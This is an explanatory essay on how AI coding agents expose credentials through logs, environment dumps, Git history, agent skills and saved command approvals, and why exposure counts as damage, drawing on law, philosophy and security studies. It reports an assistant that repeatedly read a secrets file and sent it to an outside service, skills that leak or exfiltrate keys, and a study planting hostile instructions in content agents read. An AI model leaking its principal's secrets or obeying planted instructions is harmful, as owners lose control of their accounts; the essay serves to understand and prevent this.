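Credentials in an encrypted file are exposed if outsiders can get the file and could feasibly guess its passphrase, however strong the encryption algorithm is. Elaine Barker says a password that guards access to keys providing 128 bits of security needs at least 128 bits of protection itself, and warns that a poorly chosen password may be far easier to guess than the encryption is to break. HMRC lets teams encrypt secrets but points out that they must then store and rotate the encryption key. Someone has to keep a passphrase safe in the same way.

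Changing the passphrase later doesn't protect copies made earlier, because the old passphrase still opens them. If the passphrase is strong, outsiders who hold the file are not in R(t) today, but they could save it and decrypt it in twenty years if someone breaks the algorithm. The exposure would then date from the day decryption became feasible. For this reason, Elaine Barker advises that once an algorithm fails, owners may have to treat keys they once sent in encrypted form as compromised. A file that no outsider could ever obtain may still be safe.

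### Cases that turn on what the credential still opens

Printing an **expired token** does not expose a credential, because the service no longer accepts the token and the owner has nothing to replace. If the agent printed it an hour before it expired, however, that was an exposure, and the owner should check what anyone did with the token during that hour.

The owner should also check what else the agent printed. The Google Workspace skill printed a refresh token beside the access token, and the refresh token may still be valid. Encryption keys need different treatment because a key that its owner stopped using last year can still decrypt last year's files, so it must stay secret for as long as those files need protection.

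If a test key opens nothing, leaking it is not exposure, for the same reason as with the expired token. Chen and colleagues discarded placeholders such as "your-api-key-here" from their search. They also tested skills with mock credentials, so a leak showed how a skill behaved without putting a real account at risk.

Many keys called test keys give access to something, such as a practice version of the payment service with invented customers. Printing one where outsiders can read it is an exposure, though the loss may be close to zero. The agent should not rely on the name alone, because a "test" key may also open the live system if someone has ignored the rules on keeping the two separate. HMRC tells teams not to share secrets between environments, and the Barker and Barker draft forbids operational use of the test keys that manufacturers supply with their products.

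### Who decides who may read the secret

Most owners never write P down. The shop's owner probably hasn't considered whether the accountant, the company that hosts the build log, or the technician who repairs the laptop may see the payment key. Whoever is responsible for the account decides who is in P. For the shop, that is the owner. A company decides through its policy or an administrator, so an employee who lends the company's key to an agent can't add outsiders to P unless the company allows it.

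The owner should settle the question, not the skill's developer or the agent. The developer can declare where a skill sends credentials, and the owner can accept or refuse. A secret management tool can then make much of P explicit by restricting each secret to certain roles, as HMRC suggests. The list of roles can still be wrong, because an administrator may grant access out of convenience without considering who needs the key.

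P can also change. When a contractor who was allowed to hold the key leaves, the owner normally withdraws that permission, but the contractor may still have a copy or remember where to find one. R(t) then contains someone outside P, although the secret hasn't moved. By the definition, the key is exposed from the day the contractor leaves, and the owner needs a new one, just as after a leak.

If an agent can't tell whether a reader belongs to P, it should assume the reader doesn't and ask the owner. An unnecessary question takes the owner a few seconds to answer, but a wrong guess may leave a copy of the key where the owner can't delete it. Often the agent won't need to ask, because it can finish the task without writing the key to the log.

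## Why exposure is damage even if nobody misuses the credential

A week after the second run, the shop's owner finds the payment key in the build log. The payment service's records show only requests that the agent made, and the checkout works. It isn't obvious that the shop has lost anything yet. The argument that it has rests on four premises:

1. A credential is valuable to its principal because only the parties the principal permits can pass as its holder.
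2. Exposure removes the principal's grounds for believing that only those parties can.
3. Restoring those grounds takes work that the task did not call for.
4. A loss of value that the task did not require, and that someone must pay to put right, is damage.

If all four hold, the agent damaged the key when it wrote it to the log, whatever the contractors do next. Who should pay is a separate question. It could be the agent's developer, or the owner who lent out a key with more permissions than the job needed.

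### How well the premises hold

Access to an account is worth having only while strangers lack it. If a payment service printed a shop's secret key on its home page, the owner's requests would still succeed, but so would everyone else's, and the owner would want the key switched off at once. The first premise therefore holds against the objection that a payment key is valuable because it takes payments, and an exposed key still does.

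Exposure does less damage when the credential guards little. A café may print its wifi password on the wall, and a key for a free data service may do little more than count someone's requests. If a stranger reads such a key, its owner may lose only a share of a quota. Exclusivity matters roughly in proportion to what an outsider could do with the credential, so exposing a key that can trigger payouts does more damage than exposing one that can only read a price list.

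The owner never had proof that outsiders lacked the key. The owner believed it because the payment service displayed the key once, the owner put it in an environment variable, and no program copied it anywhere else. Once the agent writes the key to a log, that last condition no longer holds, and how much less sure the owner should be depends on who could open the log. To use invented figures, suppose the owner was 99.9% sure beforehand, and each of eight contractors who could open the log had an independent 5% chance of having kept a copy. The chance that no outsider has the key drops to 0.999 × 0.95^8, or about 66%. With one contractor and a 0.1% chance, it drops only to 99.8%.

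The premise covers an owner who never looks at the log only if "grounds" means the key's actual history rather than what the owner believes about it. In a false alarm, perhaps after the agent has deleted its own logs, the owner may go to just as much trouble to replace a key that nobody exposed. That loss is real, but it comes from damage to the record rather than to the secret, so this argument doesn't cover it.

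The work in the third premise is usually rotation, and the amount depends largely on how many systems use the key. But if the log's host keeps a complete access record and it shows that nobody opened the file, the owner can delete the file and keep the key, and the damage is an hour spent reading the record. The premise can be false for short-lived credentials. Replacing an access token with ten minutes left takes no extra work, because the program would have fetched a new one anyway. At most, the owner may want to check what happened in those ten minutes.

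The fourth premise is closer to a definition than a claim, so it should be judged by how sensibly it classifies cases. Some providers accept a key only in the web address, where a server may log it. If the owner knows this and orders the call anyway, a log entry is part of the task and is not damage under this premise. If the provider also accepts the key in a header but the agent puts it in the address, the log entry is avoidable and counts as damage.

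The words "must pay" could also mislead, because an owner can leave an exposed key in place and hope nobody misuses it, just as a car owner can leave a dent unrepaired. "Must" means only that restoring the lost value takes someone's money or time.

### Lost keys, trade secrets and confidences

English courts have explained fair wear and tear as the result of a tenant's reasonable use of the home and the ordinary operation of natural forces. A tenant owes nothing for wearing a carpet thin by walking on it, but burning it with an iron is damage.

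The shop's agent is more like a tenant who loses the front-door key. The door and lock are undamaged and the other keys still work, but the landlord may reasonably want a new lock because someone may have found the missing key. In England, the Tenant Fees Act 2019 allows a landlord to charge a tenant for a lost key, up to the reasonable costs that the landlord can support with written evidence. The landlord can charge these costs even if there has been no burglary, though whether they include a new lock depends on the circumstances.

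The comparison with a lost metal key fails because the tenant notices that the metal key is missing. The Act permits a charge when a key is lost, but if the tenant let a stranger photograph the key, and the stranger cut a copy from the picture, nobody would have lost a key. An exposed API key is like the photographed one. It is also often easier to exploit than a metal key found on the pavement, because its prefix may identify the service that accepts it, while the metal key has no address on it.

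Trade-secret law deals with losses in which the owner still has the information. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court considered health and safety data that the chemical company Monsanto had submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency to register pesticides. The Court held that such data could be property, and that the right to exclude others was central to it. An owner who discloses a trade secret to people with no duty to keep it confidential loses the property right. The Court recognised that the data might remain useful to Monsanto after disclosure, but it located the value of the right in the competitive advantage that exclusive access gave the company, which is very nearly the first premise.

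Monsanto could not replace its data with other data that did the same job, so disclosure could destroy the whole value of the secret. The shop's key, by contrast, is a random string with no value of its own, and the payment service can issue another in a moment. If nobody misuses the old key in the meantime, the owner loses no more than the time and money it takes to switch keys.

A trade secret can survive disclosure to people who have agreed to keep it, so a contractor's confidentiality agreement might save Monsanto's property. The same agreement makes misuse of the shop's key less likely, but the owner still never gave the contractors permission to read the key.

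The law of agency governs people who act for someone else, called the principal, and it treats using and telling as different matters. Section 8.05 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US law by the American Law Institute, bars agents from using the principal's property for their own purposes or a third party's. It separately bars them from using or communicating the principal's confidential information for such purposes. A bookkeeper would breach the first duty by buying lunch with the company card and the second by passing the client list to a competitor.

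Accidentally printing a credential to a build log serves nobody's purposes, so it falls outside both duties in section 8.05. A human employee who did the same would more likely have breached the general duty of care in section 8.08. Section 8.05 therefore supports the distinction between using a thing and revealing it, but it doesn't help determine whether revealing it carelessly is damage.

Software does not owe these duties in any case. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue against applying agency law directly to AI agents, which they regard as fundamentally software. They use the law to specify harms to avoid and goals to meet through engineering, for example in the interfaces through which an agent reaches other services. They also find that computer science's theory of agents lacks the fiduciary duties of loyalty and of avoiding conflicts of interest,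 and propose adding these to the training that aligns a model's behaviour with human values. On that approach, the duty of confidentiality becomes a design requirement that an agent should not be able to disclose what its principal lent it in confidence, whatever its reason for doing so.

### If nobody read the log

Suppose none of the eight contractors ever opened the log. The agent still damaged the owner's key by exposing it, even though nobody took it and the chance that someone would has passed.

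Tort law, which lets people sue over wrongs other than broken contracts, generally requires harm for liability, according to scholars whose statements Adar and Perry (2023) collect in *Negligence Without Harm*. Scheuerman (2013), in *Against Liability for Private Risk Exposure*, discusses Toyota owners who sued over a defect that many of them had never experienced, and who did not claim that it had distressed them.

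Philosophers and legal theorists disagree about whether the risk is itself a harm. Finkelstein (2003) argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* that it is, because people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, and someone who imposes such a risk damages that interest and leaves them worse off. Finkelstein also argues that, other things being equal, people would rather not face a chance of harm, and that thwarting this preference harms them. On this view, the shop's owner was worse off as soon as the key appeared in the log.

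Stephen Perry (2003) disagrees in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*. He holds that a harm sets back one of a person's core interests, which plausibly include health, autonomy, privacy and various property interests. People also have secondary interests, which matter because they protect the core ones. For example, my interest in your not putting me at risk of injury derives from my interest in not being injured. Setting back a secondary interest can violate a right, but Perry's intuition is that it isn't harm.

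Perry applies this to trespass. The law protects a landowner's right to exclusive possession for the sake of other interests, such as privacy, so a trespass can be harmless. An owner's exclusive knowledge of a key seems much the same, since its secrecy matters because it protects the money in the account. If so, a leak that nobody reads sets back only a secondary interest, although Perry counts some property interests as core and doesn't specify which.

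Perry would say something similar about an agent that ignored an instruction never to print keys. In one of Perry's examples, someone promises to turn a pirouette at a certain time and doesn't. The person they promised didn't rely on the promise and never finds out it was broken. The promise-breaker has violated a right without doing harm.

Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, accepts much of this framework but objects that Perry assumes the conclusion. Perry asks the reader to suppose that a risk sets back no core interest, then concludes that it does no harm. Placani argues that some risks do set back a core interest, dignity. Someone who aims a gun at another person treats that person as a target, which is a harm even if a passing car blocks the shot. But Placani limits the argument to risks imposed intentionally, without consent, and in order to cause harm. Reckless and negligent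 risks may also offend dignity, but Placani leaves open which ones do. A coding agent that prints a key while debugging a deployment is not trying to harm anyone, so the argument gives little support to the claim that the exposure itself harms the shop's owner.

Placani's answer to a worry about double counting is more useful here. If every risk were a harm, a person with a broken leg might seem to have suffered the break plus all the risks that preceded it. Placani replies that the final harm absorbs the earlier ones. So if a contractor uses the shop's key to steal $5,000, the owner shouldn't add a charge for the risk of losing it. The cost of replacing the key is different, because the owner must still pay it after recovering the money.

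In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe rejects the views of both Finkelstein and Placani. Rowe focuses on pure risks, which never lead to the harm they threaten and which the victim doesn't know about. In one case, Beth points her six-shooter at Adam and pulls the trigger, believing it holds one bullet, but she has loaded a blank by mistake. The risk exists only as a degree of belief in Beth's mind, and Rowe argues that a belief can't set back Adam's interests.

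In another case, where the danger is real, a lottery machine with twenty balls will fire a loaded gun at Adam if it draws number 13. Rowe imagines that a rational guardian of Adam's interests hears from a perfect predictor that 13 will not come up. The guardian would pay nothing to remove the risk. Rowe reasons that if risk were itself a harm, removing it should be worth something.

The guardian test gives an uncomfortable result in the shop case, because a guardian who knew that no contractor would ever open the log would spend nothing on a new key.

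Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that a risk can be as much a fact about the world as a temperature. The relevant probability is the one an ideal reasoner would assign with the best possible information about the facts. If such a reasoner would still see some chance of 13, Adam faces a real risk and may be worse off for it, even though he doesn't know it. The probability is zero, and there was no objective risk, if a perfect predictor can rule 13 out.

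Even this defence doesn't help much once the owner has deleted the unread log. Whether a contractor copied the key is settled by then, so the ideal reasoner knows that nobody did and assigns copying a probability of zero. There could have been a risk in Stefánsson's sense only while the log was still open.

Philosophers disagree about whether risk is itself a harm. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, says the dominant view is that it is not, and defends a version of the desire-based view against it. Others doubt that liability requires harm. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend David McCarthy's proposal that people are liable for imposing the risk itself. But an argument about leaked keys would be weak if it depended on one side of this dispute being right.

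### What courts ask of data-breach victims

US federal courts face this question in practice when people sue a company for exposing their personal data. A plaintiff needs standing, which requires a concrete injury that is actual or imminent. Courts have widely applied *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), a case about government surveillance, to data breaches. In that case, lawyers, journalists and human rights groups sued because they feared that the government would intercept their calls, and some had paid to travel to talk in person. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the threatened injury had to be certainly impending, and that the plaintiffs could not create standing by spending money to avoid a hypothetical harm. A footnote left some room for cases in which a substantial risk of harm prompts people to reasonably spend money to avoid it.

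If that reasoning applied to the shop, the cost of a new key might look self-inflicted. A federal appeals court had already reasoned similarly in *Reilly v. Ceridian* (2011), after a hacker got into a payroll company's systems. Nobody knew whether the hacker had read, copied or understood the data, and the court held that the employees could not sue over the risk or the money they had spent guarding against it. Another appeals court was more receptive to customers' claims in *Remijas v. Neiman Marcus* (2015), where thieves had deliberately taken card numbers and some customers had already seen fraudulent charges.

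*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) was a class action by people whom a credit bureau had marked as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The bureau had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to other businesses, and the Supreme Court held that these people had suffered a concrete harm. The other 6,332 could not claim damages over their files, because the bureau had not sent those files to anyone during the period at issue. The majority compared an unsent file to a defamatory letter left in its writer's desk drawer. It said that a risk of future harm might justify an order to stop, but could not support damages unless the risk itself had caused a separate harm.

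The build log case falls between the letter in the drawer and the letter in the post, because the agent put the key where outsiders could get it, but perhaps none did.

The law professors Daniel Solove and Danielle Citron think the courts have been too strict. In *Risk and Anxiety* (2018), they argued that the law already compensates for risk elsewhere, for example when a doctor's mistake costs a patient a chance of recovery, or when people exposed to a toxic substance need medical monitoring. Thieves can hold stolen data for years before using it, and victims reasonably spend time and money protecting themselves in the meantime. After the TransUnion decision, Solove and Citron also objected that the Court had overridden Congress, which had given consumers the right to sue.

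Their argument about reasonable precautions also applies to credentials, where the loss is easier to measure. A person whose social security number has leaked can rarely get a new one, so the danger may last for life and is hard to price. The shop's owner can remove most of the danger by replacing the key, and the cost of replacing it is a fair measure of the loss. The rulings apply poorly because they are about standing, which determines who may bring a case in federal court, and a person can lose money in ways that never come before one.

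### The argument without risk as a harm

The four premises do not include the claim that risk is a harm. The first two describe what makes a credential worth having and how exposure undermines it, and the fourth concerns the value of a resource, not the welfare of a person. A reader who agrees with Perry and Rowe that risk is not itself a harm can therefore accept these three, and the argument depends mainly on the third premise, that putting things right takes extra work.

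Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, helps to show why this is enough. Bowen argues that risk is never harmful, or is harmful only in a small range of cases. In one example, Shooter plays one round of Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate, Target, and the gun doesn't fire. If Target learns of it the next morning, she may buy a lock for her door, stay with friends or move out. Bowen accepts that these consequences may harm her, but calls them downstream of the risk and contingent, because she might never have found out.

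The owner's new key is like Target's new lock. Replacing the key takes money and time, which are among the owner's core interests if anything about a shop is. On Bowen's account, the agent can therefore harm the owner by printing the key to the log and prompting its replacement, even if the risk itself was harmless.

The objection in *Clapper*, that people cannot turn a fear into an injury by spending money on it, has some force here. It applies to an owner who replaces every key each time a contractor walks past the office. But an owner who finds a live payment key in a file that eight outsiders could open has evidence of a risk, and would be careless to ignore it. Replacing that key is a reasonable expense at the time, even if it later turns out that nobody had looked.

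Rowe's guardian doesn't show that the owner wasted the money. A guardian who could foresee every contractor's actions would have little use for a secret key, because the guardian could tell the payment service which requests came from the shop. People rely on passwords and keys because nobody has that kind of knowledge, so a credential's value depends on what a careful person with ordinary information can conclude from it. Similarly, a used car with no service record sells for less, even if a previous owner maintained it perfectly.

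The remaining case is a leak that nobody reads or discovers. Years later the owner retires the key on schedule, without having suffered any consequences. Perry, Rowe and Bowen would say that this owner was never harmed, and they are probably right. But the key was still worth less in those years to anyone who knew its history, just as a roof beam with a hidden crack is worth less even if the building is demolished before the crack spreads. Refusing to call this damage would change little about what owners should do, but it would be a bad rule for judging agents, because an agent that hid its leaks would appear to do less damage than one that reported them.

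### Automatic replacement and keys due for replacement

A leak does damage even if the shop's system automatically replaces the payment key every night. If the agent prints the key at noon, the owner must either replace it an extra time or leave it usable until midnight, which may be long enough for a thief to use it. Someone also has to check the afternoon's requests.

Exposing a key damages it even if the company expects its agents to leak a certain number of keys each year and budgets for the loss. The budget makes the loss foreseeable, but shops also budget for shoplifting and don't consider it normal use of the shop. A leak isn't ordinary wear, because using a key as intended rarely involves printing it where outsiders can read it.

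Automation can still make the damage very small. If a key lasts five minutes and can only read a price list, its exposure may not be worth anyone's attention. This is consistent with the premises, since the damage shrinks with the work needed to repair it. Such a leak need not be serious just because a leaked payout key is.

A related objection concerns a key that the owner was going to replace tomorrow anyway. Whether the leak leaves the owner worse off today depends on what we compare their position with. A counterfactual test compares it with what it would have been without the leak, while a historical test compares it with what it was before the leak. On the counterfactual test, the leak may make almost no difference by tomorrow evening.

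Perry prefers the historical test for harm, partly because of cases like *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), in which two fires joined and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone. The counterfactual test implies that whoever started one fire did no harm, because the other would have destroyed the house anyway. The historical test avoids this, since the owner had a house before the fires and none afterwards. By the same test, exposing the key harmed the shop, because this morning only permitted parties could read the key and that is no longer true.

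How much the owner should get back is a separate question. Perry thinks that compensation should often follow the counterfactual comparison, even though harm should not. Deposit adjudicators in England reason in roughly this way about carpets. A tenant who ruins a carpet with one year of life left owes about a year's worth of carpet, not the price of a new one. The agent has still damaged the key that was due for replacement tomorrow, but on the same principle the owner should get back only a small amount, to cover the work of replacing the key a day early and checking what happened before then.

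A leak does more damage if its effects can outlast the key. A contractor who uses a leaked key to trigger a payout this afternoon keeps the money even if the owner revokes the key tomorrow. Changing an encryption key on schedule also does little to contain a leak, because the old key still opens any old files an outsider has copied.

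## How agents leak secrets into logs and repositories

In the shop's second run, the payment key reached outsiders through a build log. A coding agent can also expose a key by committing it to a Git repository, where it stays in the history even after someone deletes the line containing it. Both kinds of leak can happen without an attacker and can start with a routine step, such as finding out why a login failed or saving finished work.

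### From a failed login to a shared log

Suppose the payment service rejects a request from the shop's agent with an authentication error. The key may be missing, mistyped or out of date, and the quickest way to check is to print everything:

1. The agent runs `printenv`, a command that prints the name and value of every environment variable.
2. The output includes the payment key and whatever else the owner has stored there:

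   ```
   PAYMENT_KEY=sk_live_EXAMPLE
   DB_PASSWORD=example-only
   MAIL_TOKEN=dummy-token
   ```

3. The program around the model adds this output to the context. The model now has three secrets, although the failed login involved only one.
4. The program saves the session as a transcript. If the agent is running inside a build system, the output goes into the build log as well.
5. The owner, still unable to fix the login, attaches the transcript to a support ticket that outsiders can read. All three secrets are now exposed.

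The agent could have looked for the fault without printing any secrets. The command `test -n "$PAYMENT_KEY" && echo set` prints "set" if the variable has a value, and nothing otherwise. The agent could also have printed the key's length, which would reveal a stray space at the end.

People already paste credentials into support tickets and chat messages. GitGuardian (2025), which sells tools for detecting leaked secrets, found them in 6.1% of tickets in Jira, which teams use to track tasks, and in 2.4% of the Slack channels it analysed. In its 2026 figures, GitGuardian reported that about 28% of incidents begin entirely outside code repositories, and that people often share credentials while trying to fix something urgent. These figures don't separate leaks by agents from leaks by people, but an agent that prints credentials while debugging gives people more of them to paste.

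TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes a case from the security company NordLayer in which a quality assurance engineer asked an AI coding assistant to examine some proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file for an access token to GitLab, a code-hosting service. The file also contained production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time it sent the contents to an outside AI service.

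In a fresh copy of the project that lacked that file, the assistant printed all of the computer's environment variables, which contained more passwords. It then told the engineer, "I leaked secrets into this session's tool output", and recommended rotating them.

The advice was sound, but the assistant gave it only after weeks of reading the same file. NordLayer's Vakaris Noreika points out that agents don't retain rules between sessions, so an assistant that recognises the mistake in one session may repeat it in the next. The project's instructions would also direct the next session to the same file. Moving the GitLab token to its own file would have been a more lasting fix than a warning, because the assistant could then have read the whole file and learned only the secret it needed. This is a single incident reported by a company that sells a monitoring product, so it shows that this can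 happen but not how often.

Some tools try to catch secrets during a session. Help Net Security's *Product showcase* (2026) describes one from GitGuardian that scans the user's prompts, the agent's commands and file reads, and the resulting output. It can block a prompt or action in which it detects a secret, but once a command has printed one, it can only notify the user. In the failed login example, it would not block `printenv`, because the text of the command contains no secret.

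### Debug output in agent skills

The NordLayer assistant printed the secrets with its own commands. An agent can also run someone else's code, which may print a secret without the agent asking it to. Chen and colleagues measured this in a study of agent skills.

Researchers took a snapshot of SkillsMP, a marketplace with 170,226 skills, on 12 February 2026 and drew a random sample of 17,022. A keyword search found nothing related to credentials in 8,343 of these, and closer analysis of the text and code narrowed the rest to 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate in a sandbox with Claude Code and mock credentials. Each credential carried a unique marker, so they could trace any leak to the skill responsible.

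Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times with hostile instructions planted in the outside content it read. Human reviewers then examined every skill that showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or any hostile run. They judged 907 of these 1,427 skills benign, 437 vulnerable through carelessness and 83 malicious. The 520 vulnerable or malicious skills made up 3.1% of the sample and had 1,708 separate issues.

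The malicious skills accounted for 337 of the issues. One of them advertised weather forecasts but sent the user's credential file to an attacker. The other 1,371 issues came from careless code, and some skills had more than one kind:

| Pattern in the vulnerable skills | Issues | Share of issues | Skills affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials in console logs, debug output or API responses | 1,007 | 73.5% | 352 |
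| Credentials written into source code, documentation or configuration files | 249 | 18.2% | 107 |
| Credentials passed in command-line arguments or web addresses | 110 | 8.0% | 77 |
| Credentials left in temporary files, caches or shell history | 5 | 0.4% | 5 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the 73.5% to debug output. Developers add print statements to check a value while they work, then publish the skill without removing them. The output is harmless on a developer's own screen, but when an agent runs the skill, the output also enters the agent's context. Many of the 1,007 issues therefore expose a secret only once an outsider can read that output.

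Chen and colleagues also state that 466 of the 520 vulnerable skills (89.6%) leak credentials during normal execution, which is hard to reconcile with their own results. In 237 of these skills, signs of a leak appeared in at most one of the three ordinary runs, and these skills reached human review only because they leaked under the planted instructions. The other 283 (54%) leaked in at least two ordinary runs. For the total to reach 466, at least 183 of the 237 would need to have leaked in exactly one. The figure of 283 is a safer estimate of how many skills leak reliably without an attacker.

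The overall rate of 3.1% is more likely too low than too high, at least for this marketplace. The code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript in detail and didn't follow a secret from one variable to another, so a skill that copied a key before printing it could be missed. Each run also stopped after two minutes.

The study measures the code in skills rather than the choices agents make. The print statement was already in the code when the agent ran it. The agent's own behaviour matters mainly in the hostile runs, where a model could have avoided exposing the key by ignoring the planted text. The study therefore doesn't estimate how often an agent would choose to run `printenv` after a failed login.

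However, AI tools may have helped write some of the careless code. Among the 107 skills with credentials in their files, about 72% had commit messages that mentioned an assistant such as Copilot, Claude or ChatGPT. Chen and colleagues suggest that coding assistants spread the habit, but they don't give the percentage for skills without leaks. The 72% may only reflect how common AI use is among people who write skills.

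### From a settings file to a public repository

Git stores a project as a series of commits, each of which is a snapshot of the project's files with a link to the commit before it. An agent can publish a key with four ordinary steps:

1. The checkout code needs the payment key, so the agent writes `PAYMENT_KEY = "sk_live_EXAMPLE"` in a file called `settings.py`. The checkout works.
2. The agent runs `git add -A`, which selects every new or changed file for the next commit, except those on an ignore list.
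3. It runs `git commit -m "Set up checkout"`, which saves the snapshot on the owner's machine.
4. It runs `git push`, which sends the commit to a hosting service such as GitHub. If the repository is public, anyone can now read the key.

Selecting every file for a commit is risky. If an agent named the files it meant to commit, both the agent and anyone reviewing the command would have a chance to notice `settings.py` on the list. But the command may run without review. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* warns that agents with automatic approval and a developer's full permissions can write to any file, run shell commands and push branches.

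The key is often in a file before the agent begins. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in public MCP configuration files, and 2,117 of them were valid. It partly blames popular setup guides, which tell users to put API keys directly in these files. An agent or a person who follows such a guide and then commits the whole folder commits the key with it.

Some secrets leak through both the repository and the model's context. Radware's *The New .env* examines instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`, which coding agents read at the start of every session. Teams commit these files so that everyone's agent follows the same conventions. If one of them contains a password, pushing the file publishes the password, and each new session copies it into a model's context.

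### Why deleting the line leaves the key behind

Suppose the owner notices the key an hour later and asks the agent to remove it. The agent deletes the line, commits and pushes. The current version of `settings.py` is clean, but Git has only added a new snapshot after the old one. Anyone with the repository can run `git log -p`, which lists the changes in each commit, and see this:

```
-PAYMENT_KEY = "sk_live_EXAMPLE"
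```

A commit that deletes a key to hide it makes the key easier to find, because the diff shows the deleted line marked with a minus sign. A commit message such as "Remove API key" makes it easier still.

To remove the key from the history, the owner has to rewrite the commit that introduced it. Git identifies each commit by a hash computed from its contents and the identifier of the commit before it, so changing one commit also changes the identifier of every later commit. The owner then has to force the hosting service to replace the old history with the new one.

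Even this cleans only one copy of the repository. A colleague who cloned it still has the old commits and may push them back by accident. A fork, which is a copy under another account, doesn't pick up the deletion automatically. Endor Labs' *Secrets in AI-Generated Code* (2026) warns that a credential may survive even after its owner has purged the commits and forced a clean history onto the server.

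The 50 or more surviving copies that Chen and colleagues found were forks of this kind. They report that developers removed hardcoded credentials from 107 repositories after the researchers reported the leaks. The 107 may be slightly too high, because they also report that developers fixed 91.6% of the hardcoded cases, and 91.6% of 107 is 98. The conclusion about forks is the same with either number. A key in a surviving copy may still work unless the developer also revoked it.

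The problem is not specific to agents. The security company Aqua scanned the 100 most popular organisations on GitHub, which had more than 50,000 public repositories. Vigilance Security Magazine's *Aqua Security finds significant exposure of enterprise secrets* reports that the scan found active secrets from organisations including Cisco and Mozilla, and that some of these secrets had been exposed for years. Aqua blamed poor coding practices and the way Git-based systems behave.

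When developers package a project as an image for Docker Hub, a service that distributes ready-to-run programs, any secret in the project folder can also end up in the image. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that GitGuardian found 613 secrets from Claude Code's settings files in public Docker Hub images. One token for the web services company Cloudflare appeared in 559 versions of a single image, and cleaning the repository would not have removed any of these copies.

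### Secret rates in agent-assisted commits

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) shows that AI-assisted commits rose through 2025, steeply in the second half. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits that year, 34% more than in 2024.

The number of commits grew even faster than the number of secrets, by 43% to about 1.94 billion, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%. This weakens the case for connecting the two trends. The growth figure for secrets is also somewhat uncertain. A year earlier, GitGuardian had put the 2024 total at 23.8 million, which would make the increase only 20%. The company appears to have since revised its 2024 count downwards.

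GitGuardian's most relevant comparison for agents puts the leak rate at 3.2% for commits that Claude Code helped to write and 1.5% for all public commits. These rates probably measure the number of secrets relative to the number of commits, rather than the share of commits that contain a secret. GitGuardian's accompanying chart counts secrets per 1,000 commits, and dividing 28.65 million secrets by 1.94 billion commits gives 14.8 per 1,000, which is almost exactly the 1.5% baseline. The 3.2% would then mean 32 secrets per 1,000 commits, and one commit with ten keys would count ten times.

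Commits with Claude Code's label contained about twice as many detected secrets as the average commit. This could have several causes other than carelessness by the agent.

Developers who chose to use Claude Code may differ from those who didn't. The number of active developers on GitHub grew by a third in 2025, and a newcomer building a first application with an agent may leak keys that an experienced programmer would not. People who use agents may also build more software that depends on outside services, and so have more keys to leak. GitGuardian's 2025 release shows how misleading such comparisons can be. Repositories that used a secrets manager, a tool designed to keep credentials out of code, leaked secrets at a rate of 5.1%, against 4.6% for GitHub overall. Secrets managers are unlikely to cause leaks, but projects with many credentials probably have more reason to adopt one.

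Commit size may also matter. An agent that commits an entire application at once has more places to leak a key than a human committing a one-line correction. Comparing leaks per line of code might show a smaller gap, or none.

GitGuardian cautions against treating the gap as simply a failure of the tool, since developers decide what to accept, edit and push, and can override a warning. This is a fair point about responsibility, but it doesn't explain the gap, because developers also decide what to push when they write the code themselves. If people review an agent's work less carefully than their own, the agent and its user together may leak more than the user would alone.

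The count also depends on what GitGuardian's detectors recognise. In its 2025 release, more than half of the detected leaks were generic secrets, such as passwords, which have no standard format. A detector relies partly on the surrounding text to identify these and can flag an invented password in a test as a real one. If agents write more tests and examples than people do, such errors would inflate their leak rate. GitGuardian sells secret detection and benefits from alarming totals, although its caution about the 3.2% goes against that interest.

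The figures are a good reason to scan agent-assisted commits carefully, but they don't show that a given developer would leak twice as often after switching to an agent. A better test would follow the same developers before and after the switch and count the working credentials they leak per line of code.

Rates from 2025 may also be out of date, because in June 2026 GitHub began automatically scanning the code that agents such as Claude and OpenAI's Codex create when they work directly within its repositories (GitHub, *Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). The scanning does not cover code an agent writes on a developer's laptop until someone pushes it.

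### Approved commands that keep their passwords

We know how one kind of Claude Code leak happens, which makes it easier to tell what the model, the program and the user each contributed. Claude Code asks permission before it runs most shell commands. If the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", the program saves a rule in `.claude/settings.local.json` inside the project folder. Some rules cover a family of commands, while others record one exact command, including any password in it. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* gives an example in which the file stores an approved request to GitLab's service, including a dummy access token.

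The file is meant to stay on the user's computer. When Claude Code creates the file, it adds it to the user's personal Git ignore list, but that list isn't copied with the project. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* explains that the list doesn't protect a clone on another machine, a folder that later becomes a repository, or a file that someone has already committed. In any of these cases, `git add -A` can pick up the file.

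Even people who work in security have missed the secrets that saved command approvals can contain. A security engineer writing for ironPeak glanced at each command for half a second before approving it, and later found the saved rules in the repository's history, with database passwords and API keys in them. UpGuard collected 18,470 files of such rules from GitHub to study the permissions that developers grant, and described this type of file as containing no credentials.

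The security company Apiiro tested that assumption at the start of November 2026. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of the file in 103,617 GitHub repositories. Of these copies, 1,122 (about 1.1%) contained at least one secret, for a total of 1,379 different secrets. More than a third of the secrets opened a database directly, and 43 were logins for public servers.

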